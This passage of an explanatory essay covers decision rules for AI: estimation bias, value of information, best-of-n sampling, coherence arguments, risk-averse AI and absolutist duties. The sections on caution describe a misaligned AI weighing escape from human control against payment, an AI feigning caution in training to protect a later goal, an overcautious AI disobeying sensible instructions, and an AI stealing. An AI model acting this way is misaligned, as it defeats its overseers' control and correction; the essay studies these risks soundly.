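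If the agent had to take one of the risky actions, its estimation errors would do no harm, because all three are worth the same. But an agent that ranks by raw estimates will reject the safe option whenever it estimates at least one risky action above 0.5. Each estimate is below 0.5 with probability 0.69, so all three are below it with probability 0.69³, or 0.33. The agent therefore makes the wrong choice about 67% of the time and loses 0.5 each time.

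The LessWrong commenter's claim about uniform optimism is still true here if we take "uniform" literally, because adding 1 to all four values doesn't change their ranking. But an agent has no reason to be optimistic about a value it already knows. If it adds 1 only to the three uncertain estimates, it rejects the safe option 97% of the time.

Subtracting the average disappointment isn't enough to fix this. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, and an agent that subtracts 0.85 from it before comparing still makes the wrong choice 24% of the time. Full shrinkage fixes the problem here, because an agent that knows the risky actions don't differ will correct all three estimates to 0.

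For an AI system, the safe option might be to stop or to ask a human. The value of stopping is often easier to estimate than the value of an ambitious plan. If the system stops only when none of its plans looks better than stopping, it will stop less often as it considers more plans:

| Risky plans considered, all truly worth 0 | Chance of passing up a safe option worth 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31% |
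| 3 | 67% |
| 10 | 97.5% |

A designer could require a plan to look better than stopping by a wide margin before the system acts on it. To keep the error rate at 5%, a plan's estimate would have to be above about 2.1 with three plans and about 2.6 with ten. The right margin depends on both the number of plans and the size of the system's errors, so a fixed margin will become too small as the system considers more plans.

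This example is deliberately unfavourable to the agent, because none of its plans is any good. Suppose instead that the plans' true values are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and so are the errors. Shrinkage then halves each estimate, so the agent should act when its best estimate is above 1. An agent that uses raw estimates acts when its best estimate is above 0.5, so it makes a mistake only when that estimate is between 0.5 and 1. With three plans, this happens about 18% of the time. An agent that is too cautious would also lose value here, because some of the plans are better than stopping.

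### Deciding whether to find out more

Asking a human can also be a way of getting information before choosing, and information usually costs something. Its value is the expected value of choosing after the agent learns the answer, minus the expected value of choosing now. In symbols,

value of information = E[highest expected value after learning] − highest expected value now.

An agent can choose between a sure 4 and a coin toss for 9 or 0. Without more information, it chooses the toss, which has an expected value of 4.5. If it could see the result before choosing, it would choose the toss on heads and the sure 4 on tails, for an expected value of ½ × 9 + ½ × 4 = 6.5. Seeing the result first is therefore worth 2, so the agent should give up 1 to see it.

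Suppose the sure outcome is worth 1 instead of 4. The agent ranks the outcomes and the two options in the same order as before. But seeing the coin now gives ½ × 9 + ½ × 1 = 5, which is only 0.5 better than the toss, so the agent shouldn't pay 1 to see it. In both versions, the information helps only on tails, when it lets the agent take the sure outcome instead of getting 0. Its value therefore depends on how much better than 0 the sure outcome is, and the original ranking doesn't include that difference.

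If we added "pay, then choose" to the list as a third option, the agent would again need only to rank the list. The new option is worth 5.5 in the first version and 4 in the second, compared with 4.5 for the toss. But the agent can't work out where the new option ranks from the order of the other two.

An agent that takes its estimates at face value has a further problem if it treats them as certain. It will calculate that nothing it could learn would change its choice, so it will never give up any expected value to ask. In the example with three risky actions, advice from someone who knew the actions' true values could save the agent 0.5 each time it was about to pass up the safe option, but the agent would value that advice at 0.

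Developers face the same question when they decide how many answers to sample. In *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026), a language model writes a first batch of answers, and a second only if the expected improvement outweighs the extra computation and delay. With our three equally likely answers, suppose the best so far scores 2. Another draw has a one-in-three chance of finding the third answer. If that answer scores 3, the expected improvement is 1/3, but if it scores 30, the expected improvement is 28/3, or about 9.3. If the computation and delay of each draw count as 1 point against the score, the developer should stop in the first case and continue in the second.

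Jacobson and colleagues point out that it is unclear what subtracting a cost from a raw reward score would mean, because reward models learn only which answers to the same prompt are better. They convert each score into a percentile, the chance that a new answer would score lower. If the best answer so far is at percentile u, written as a fraction, the expected improvement from one more draw is

(1 − u)²/2.

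With a cost of 0.005 per draw, drawing again is worthwhile until u reaches 0.9. If a busy server quadruples that cost, the developer should stop at 0.8, so a fixed threshold is right only for a fixed cost. Their method lowers the threshold when the first batch was slow, and in simulations it reached the same reward as ordinary best-of-n at a lower total cost.

Percentiles measure the size of the improvement so that developers can compare it with a cost, but they reflect only how an answer ranks among the model's other answers. If the scores are already comparable across prompts, as when they record whether a mathematical answer is correct, using percentiles maximizes how well each answer does relative to others on its own prompt. Jacobson and colleagues note that using the original scores would maximize average accuracy instead.

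## Proposals for how advanced AI should weigh large stakes

Developers can choose among these rules for today's systems, but some people expect very capable AI to end up maximizing expected utility whatever its developers intended. Developers would then have to influence the AI's utilities, especially how fast they rise with the stakes. One recent proposal would make large gains count for less, and another would forbid some ways of getting them.

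### Would a capable AI maximize expected utility anyway?

Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. If it starts with an apple, then after three swaps it has the apple back and is three pence poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. It works because the agent's preferences violate Transitivity, and agents that violate some of von Neumann and Morgenstern's other axioms can be exploited in similar ways. According to coherence arguments, a capable AI would avoid such losses, so it would satisfy the axioms and behave as if it maximized expected utility.

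Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traces this reasoning to Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky and rejects each step of it. One problem is that nobody has found a money pump for Continuity. An agent that violates this axiom might pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of some terrible outcome, and also pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of it. The agent isn't certain to lose anything by doing this, though it may seem extravagant.

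Bales also doubts that an AI would satisfy the other axioms completely. Company boards vote by majority, and three directors with consistent preferences can produce a cycle like the one with the fruit, yet companies survive fierce competition. A money pump can harm an agent only if someone knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and has the goods to trade. Fraud and threats also work on agents that satisfy the axioms. Full consistency requires an unmanageable amount of computation when an agent describes the world in detail. Bales thinks competition may push AI towards approximate consistency, mostly in situations it often meets or where others are likely to exploit it.

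His last objection is that we can't predict anything from the conclusion alone. We can describe the fruit trader as an agent that values a banana most at the first swap, a carrot most at the second and an apple most at the third. If we assign a utility of 1 to whatever an agent does and 0 to everything else, any behaviour maximizes expected utility. The conclusion helps us predict behaviour only if we know something about which utilities the AI is likely to have.

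Such behaviour also would not show that the AI calculates expected values. As Bales points out, the claim that an agent acts as if it maximized expected utility is not about its internal structure. The comparison-only agent could satisfy all the axioms without producing a total. Coherence arguments therefore give little support to the magnitude view. But if an AI chooses consistently between gambles, its choices reveal the relative sizes of its utilities, and training might be able to change those relative sizes.

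### Making large gains count for less

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AIs so that each extra dollar or unit of computing power adds less utility than the one before. Such an AI would choose $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble pays $50 on average.

An agent with a square-root utility chooses the sure $40. Its utility is √40, or about 6.3, while the gamble has an expected utility of ½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5. The table compares this agent with one that values money in proportion to its amount and one that uses the curve Forethought recommends.

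| Utility of w dollars | Sure $40 | Even chance of $100 | Chance of $100 that would equal a sure $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 40 | 50 | 40% |
| √w | 6.3 | 5 | 63% |
| 1 − e^(−0.01w) | 0.330 | 0.316 | 52% |

All three agents prefer $100 to $40 and $40 to nothing, and all three take the option with the highest expected utility. They differ only in where they place the utility of $40 between that of nothing and that of $100. The proposal therefore depends entirely on the relative sizes of the utilities used in the calculation. A supporter of the ranking view can still accept it, because the agent uses expected utilities only to find the highest.

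The recommended curve is called constant absolute risk aversion, and its general form is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth and a larger α makes it more cautious. Forethought uses α = 0.01 as its main example. The AI is then indifferent between the coin toss and a sure $38, so it only narrowly prefers the $40.

An AI with this curve makes the same choices however rich it is. If it already has $10,000, every outcome rises by $10,000, which multiplies each e^(−0.01w) by the same number. This is a positive affine transformation of the utilities, so the AI's choices stay the same. By contrast, a square-root agent with $10,000 would take the coin toss, which has an expected utility of 100.25 against 100.20 for the sure $40.

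The curve also has an upper limit of 1, and $1,000 already has a utility of 0.99995, so a larger prize can add almost nothing. This is a form of bounded utility, one of the answers to Pascal's mugging. With a square-root utility, a large enough prize would outweigh any sure sum, however unlikely the prize.

### Why caution might make an AI safer

A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what its developers intended, might gain enormously by escaping human control. Suppose it gives itself a 50% chance of success and values resources in proportion to their amount. It would then expect to gain more by cooperating only if people offered it more than half of the resources it could seize.

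A cautious AI would accept much less. Suppose that failure would leave it with nothing, and that it sees a 51% chance that people will really pay the x dollars they promise. With α = 0.01, it prefers to cooperate if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which is true when x is more than 100 × ln 51, or about $393. Even if α were 10,000 times smaller, the necessary payment would be only about $3.9 million. Forethought recommends paying far more than the minimum, partly as a margin for error and partly because future AIs may deserve payment.

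The offer works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion, so it wouldn't restrain an AI that was almost sure of winning. Forethought hopes to make deals with less powerful systems first and use their work to align later ones.

Too much caution can also lead an AI to steal. Suppose it can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. With α = 0.01, it cooperates. With the more cautious α = 0.1, it steals, because stealing has an expected utility of 0.63 and cooperating has 0.51.

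Preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe looks silly, but a clever AI would not necessarily reason its way out of it. The usual argument against caution is that good gambles average out over many repetitions. This doesn't apply to an agent with the recommended curve, which values 100 independent tosses at exactly 100 times the value of one, or about $3,799. It would still take a sure $4,000, although the tosses would pay more about 97% of the time. By contrast, a square-root agent that starts with nothing would refuse a single toss but accept the hundred. Money pumps also give the AI no reason to change, since its preferences satisfy the axioms. Forethought infers that the preferences would probably be stable, which is plausible as far as these arguments go, though an AI could abandon them for some other reason.

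### Large losses

On this curve, no gain can raise utility by more than 1, but a loss can lower it without limit. At α = 0.01, losing $4,000 has a utility of 1 − e^40, or about −2.4 × 10¹⁷. Even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of that loss lowers expected utility by about 235, and the AI would pay up to about $547 to avoid it. So the curve protects against a mugger who promises an enormous benefit, but not against one who threatens a loss.

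This matters most if the AI also cares about something like human welfare and is equally cautious about it. Such an AI might disobey a sensible instruction because obeying would slightly raise the chance of a terrible future. Forethought replies that the AI could spend its payment on making a catastrophe less bad, which is almost as attractive as preventing it under the AI's utility curve. An extra $394 removes about 98% of the disutility of any large loss. If the AI is at least 90% sure that it could receive and spend its payment during a catastrophe, it will tolerate instructions that make a catastrophe about ten times as likely.

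When the original risk is tiny, however, an instruction might multiply it by 1,000, and the AI would then have to be more than 99.9% sure of being paid. Forethought accepts that this problem remains and advises companies not to combine such caution with an unconstrained goal of maximizing welfare. It prefers an AI that follows instructions within fixed limits.

### Would a cautious AI be useful, and what would it want?

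Forethought argues that an AI that is cautious about its own resources won't necessarily invest its employer's money too timidly. Hedge fund traders are usually cautious about their personal wealth, but their bonuses can make them take bigger risks with the fund's money. A similar payment scheme could work for an AI.

Another worry is that the AI will stop trying once it is rich, since an extra dollar adds so little utility. Forethought thinks this objection reads too much into utilities. If going from $10 to $11 adds more utility than going from $1,000 to $1,001, this means only that the AI prefers an even chance of $11 or $1,000 to an even chance of $10 or $1,001. We can't infer from this how hard the AI will work for either dollar.

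This reply uses the representational reading of utility, on which utilities only describe preferences. The reply is sound as long as effort doesn't enter into those preferences. Suppose instead that the effort of earning a dollar lowers the AI's utility by 0.001. An AI with $10 gains 0.009 utility from another dollar and will work for it, but once it has $1,000, another dollar adds less than a millionth and it won't. Forethought hopes that training can make AIs work equally hard at any level of wealth, but that would be a separate task from making them cautious.

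Another objection is that training an AI to be cautious about money might not change its ultimate goal, such as making paperclips, if it values money only as a means to that goal. Forethought argues that the training would change that goal too. If an AI values paperclips in proportion to their number, knows that each dollar buys the same number of them, and acts sensibly on its beliefs, it can't be cautious about money. Training it to be cautious must therefore change its goal, its beliefs or its judgement. Mistaken beliefs and poor judgement would hurt its performance elsewhere in training, so Forethought expects the goal to change.

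Forethought presents this as a conjecture, and it could fail. An AI that understood its situation might act cautiously during training to protect a goal it meant to pursue later. An AI might also learn a habit that it applies only to gambles with stated sums.

Part of the training proposal addresses the second problem by paying the AI during its ordinary training. The developer sets each payment so that the utility it adds is proportional to the reward. In a simple one-step version for an AI that starts with nothing, the payment is

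payment = −(1/α) × ln(1 − β × reward),

where β sets the scale. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.5, a reward of 1 earns $69 and a reward of 0.5 earns $29. The sure $29 has the same expected utility as an even chance of $69 or nothing, just as a sure reward of 0.5 equals an even chance of 1 or 0. Expected reward and expected utility then put all policies in the same order, so training for one also trains for the other. But they do so only because the developer has chosen the sizes of the payments to fit the curve.

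### Does caution about small sums carry over?

Developers can afford to train AIs only on small real payments, while a choice about taking over the world would involve enormous stakes. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, tested whether caution learned at small stakes carries over to enormous ones. They trained language models on hypothetical gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered them gambles with astronomically larger prizes. In each test, a "Cooperate" option gave a higher chance of a smaller payoff. The main model was Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model.

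| Training method | How it works | Rate of choosing "Cooperate" at the highest stakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model imitates worked answers | About 70% |
| Tie training | The same, but some questions have equally good options | About 70% |
| Direct preference optimization | The model learns from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Activation steering | Researchers adjust the model's internal signals as it answers | 39% |

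They found similar effects in smaller and larger Qwen models and in models from the Gemma and Llama families. A separate reward model scored cautious reasoning higher than reckless or timid reasoning in 99.6% of pairs, though judging a finished answer is easier than producing one.

These are large changes, and Zhang and colleagues say the caution carried over, at least partially, across 98 orders of magnitude. But even the best models chose the risky option about a third of the time, so Zhang and colleagues don't consider the method a reliable safeguard. The tests also used imaginary money, and choosing an option in a questionnaire is very different from turning down real power.

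A high score doesn't prove that a model has learned the curve, either. One benchmark question offers a choice between two gambles. The first has an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing $70,000, and the second has a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing $70,000. The curve favours the first, but so does the rule of picking whichever gamble is less likely to lose money. At high stakes, nearly every gain has a utility close to 1, so a model can often find the right answer from the probabilities alone. Only gambles close to the point of indifference can test whether it has learned the right utilities.

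*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), a follow-up by Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, again with Thornley, included such gambles. The researchers wrote a first-person description of a cautious character, then trained models to behave as if this description were always in their instructions. The training included no menus of two gambles with stated probabilities.

When they changed the format of the test, for example by replacing numbers with words like "likely", their best versions of two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46–57% for versions trained with Zhang and colleagues' methods. On two Gemma models, these older methods did as well or better. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question near the point of indifference, so it had learned to avoid risk without learning how much risk to accept. Training also had an unintended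 side effect in all four models, a stronger preference for immediate rewards.

### Forbidding some means whatever the gain

An AI with the recommended curve would still do anything with a high enough expected utility. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes that some acts, such as killing people, be off limits whatever they would achieve.

His main reason is that an AI's wish to do such a thing is evidence that its judgement is faulty. Suppose we think there is a one-in-a-million chance that we would really want millions of people killed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that an AI will wrongly conclude that we would. An AI that wants to kill them is then about 1,000 times as likely to be wrong as right. As with the suspiciously high scores in Liu and Tsay's model, an extreme result casts doubt on the process that produced it. Barrington adds that an AI with a duty not to interfere with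 its own shutdown could let people switch it off even if it would prefer to keep running.

In its simplest form, such an AI compares options by how well they respect its duties, and considers their value only to break ties. A dictionary sorts words in the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. No assignment of real numbers can represent this ranking by expected utility if the chance of breaking a duty can be arbitrarily small. Suppose curing a headache is better than doing nothing, and doing nothing is better than killing someone. The AI refuses every gamble that cures the headache with probability p and otherwise kills, even when p is extremely close to 1. An expected utility could match this only if

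(nothing − killing) / (cure − killing) ≥ p

for every p below 1. The fraction would have to be 1, which would make the cure no better than nothing. The ranking violates Continuity, the axiom for which Bales found no money pump. We can still represent it with two numbers for each option, compared in order.

A single expected-value score can be enough to rule out dangerous acts if gains have an upper limit and the risks of dangerous acts have a lower limit. Suppose no gain is worth more than 1 and every dangerous act has at least a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. An AI that maximizes expected value, with a penalty of more than a million for each death, will then always prefer doing nothing to a dangerous act. Without such limits, no finite penalty can guarantee this.

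The strict rule would also make an AI useless, because even driving to a supermarket carries some risk of killing a pedestrian. Barrington therefore multiplies each violation by its probability, adds up the results and rounds the total. If the AI rounds to the nearest 0.1 deaths, a 1% risk of killing one person counts as zero, and the AI decides by the value of the outcomes. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a billion people counts as a million deaths and stays forbidden. Rounding the total improves on ignoring small probabilities, which would dismiss a tiny chance of killing a billion people as readily as the same chance of killing one. An AI that rounds will still prefer a safe drink to one with a tiny chance of being poisoned, because a death is a bad outcome as well as a breach of duty.

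But rounding breaks the Independence axiom, so an expected utility can't represent the new rule either. In Barrington's example, Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded.

| | The loaded chamber comes up (1%) | Another chamber comes up (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ronnie pulls the trigger | Amber dies | Amber gets a fright |
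| Ronnie doesn't pull it | Many other people die | Nothing happens |

If Ronnie knew the loaded chamber was next, his duty would forbid him to pull the trigger. If he knew it wasn't, he would have no reason to frighten Amber by pulling it. But he doesn't know, and his 1% risk of killing her rounds to zero, so he should pull the trigger to protect the others. Barrington finds this reasonable for someone who has duties and also cares about outcomes.

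A familiar weakness of the rule is that it ignores small risks even when they add up. If an AI took a thousand actions that each had a one-in-a-thousand risk of killing someone, it would round every risk to zero, although together the actions would probably kill someone. Barrington suggests rounding more finely after the AI has taken some risks, which would require it to keep a running total.

This version of an absolute ban needs more information about sizes than expected utility does, even though a ban sounds like a matter of pure ranking. Changing the zero point or the unit doesn't affect how expected utility ranks options, but it can affect the result of rounding. Adding 0.045 to every option's expected number of deaths would raise a 1% risk of killing one person from 0.01 to 0.055, which rounds to 0.1. Doing nothing would still round to zero, so the AI would refuse a risk it previously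 accepted. Multiplying every number by ten would have the same effect.

An AI that gives up value to keep a duty isn't worse off by its own standards, so coherence arguments don't show that it would drop its duties to avoid losses. Training can also reward it for staying within its limits. Barrington imagines a painkiller that cures a headache but has a 50% chance of killing the patient. A developer could penalize the AI for prescribing it even when the patient recovers, or use a separate system to veto dangerous acts. It is harder to describe the forbidden acts without leaving loopholes. An AI forbidden to kill might make people so miserable that they kill themselves. A quantilizer limits harms that nobody thought to list, while an absolutist AI has to recognize each kind of harm before it can refuse to cause it.

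### Whose attitude to risk?

An AI agent often acts with someone else's money or safety at stake, and the caution that makes it safe to employ may be wrong for those decisions. Forethought wants to keep an AI's caution about its own stakes separate from how it decides for others, but training may not separate them. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, caution about the AI's own money partly carried over to computing time, lives saved and money for a user. Dhoot and colleagues found a strong effect on computing time in their Gemma models and weaker effects on lives and users' money.

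This kind of carry-over could do harm. An AI that applied the recommended curve to lives, with α = 0.01 per life, would save 70 people for certain rather than take a 50% chance of saving a million.

Users also differ in how much risk they will accept. One person may give up a sure $4,000 for a 50% chance of $9,000, while another wants at least a two-in-three chance. An agent with one fixed attitude toward risk will make the wrong choice for one of them. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model whose caution users can adjust each time they use it, without retraining. An agent could ask a user about a few gambles and set its caution to match the answers.

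The user's answers are a good guide to investing the user's own savings, but they don't settle how much danger the agent may impose on other people, since enjoying gambling doesn't give someone the right to gamble with a neighbour's house. A developer could let users choose how cautious the agent is with their own money and set fixed limits on risks to everyone else, but would then have to decide how much risk to others is acceptable.
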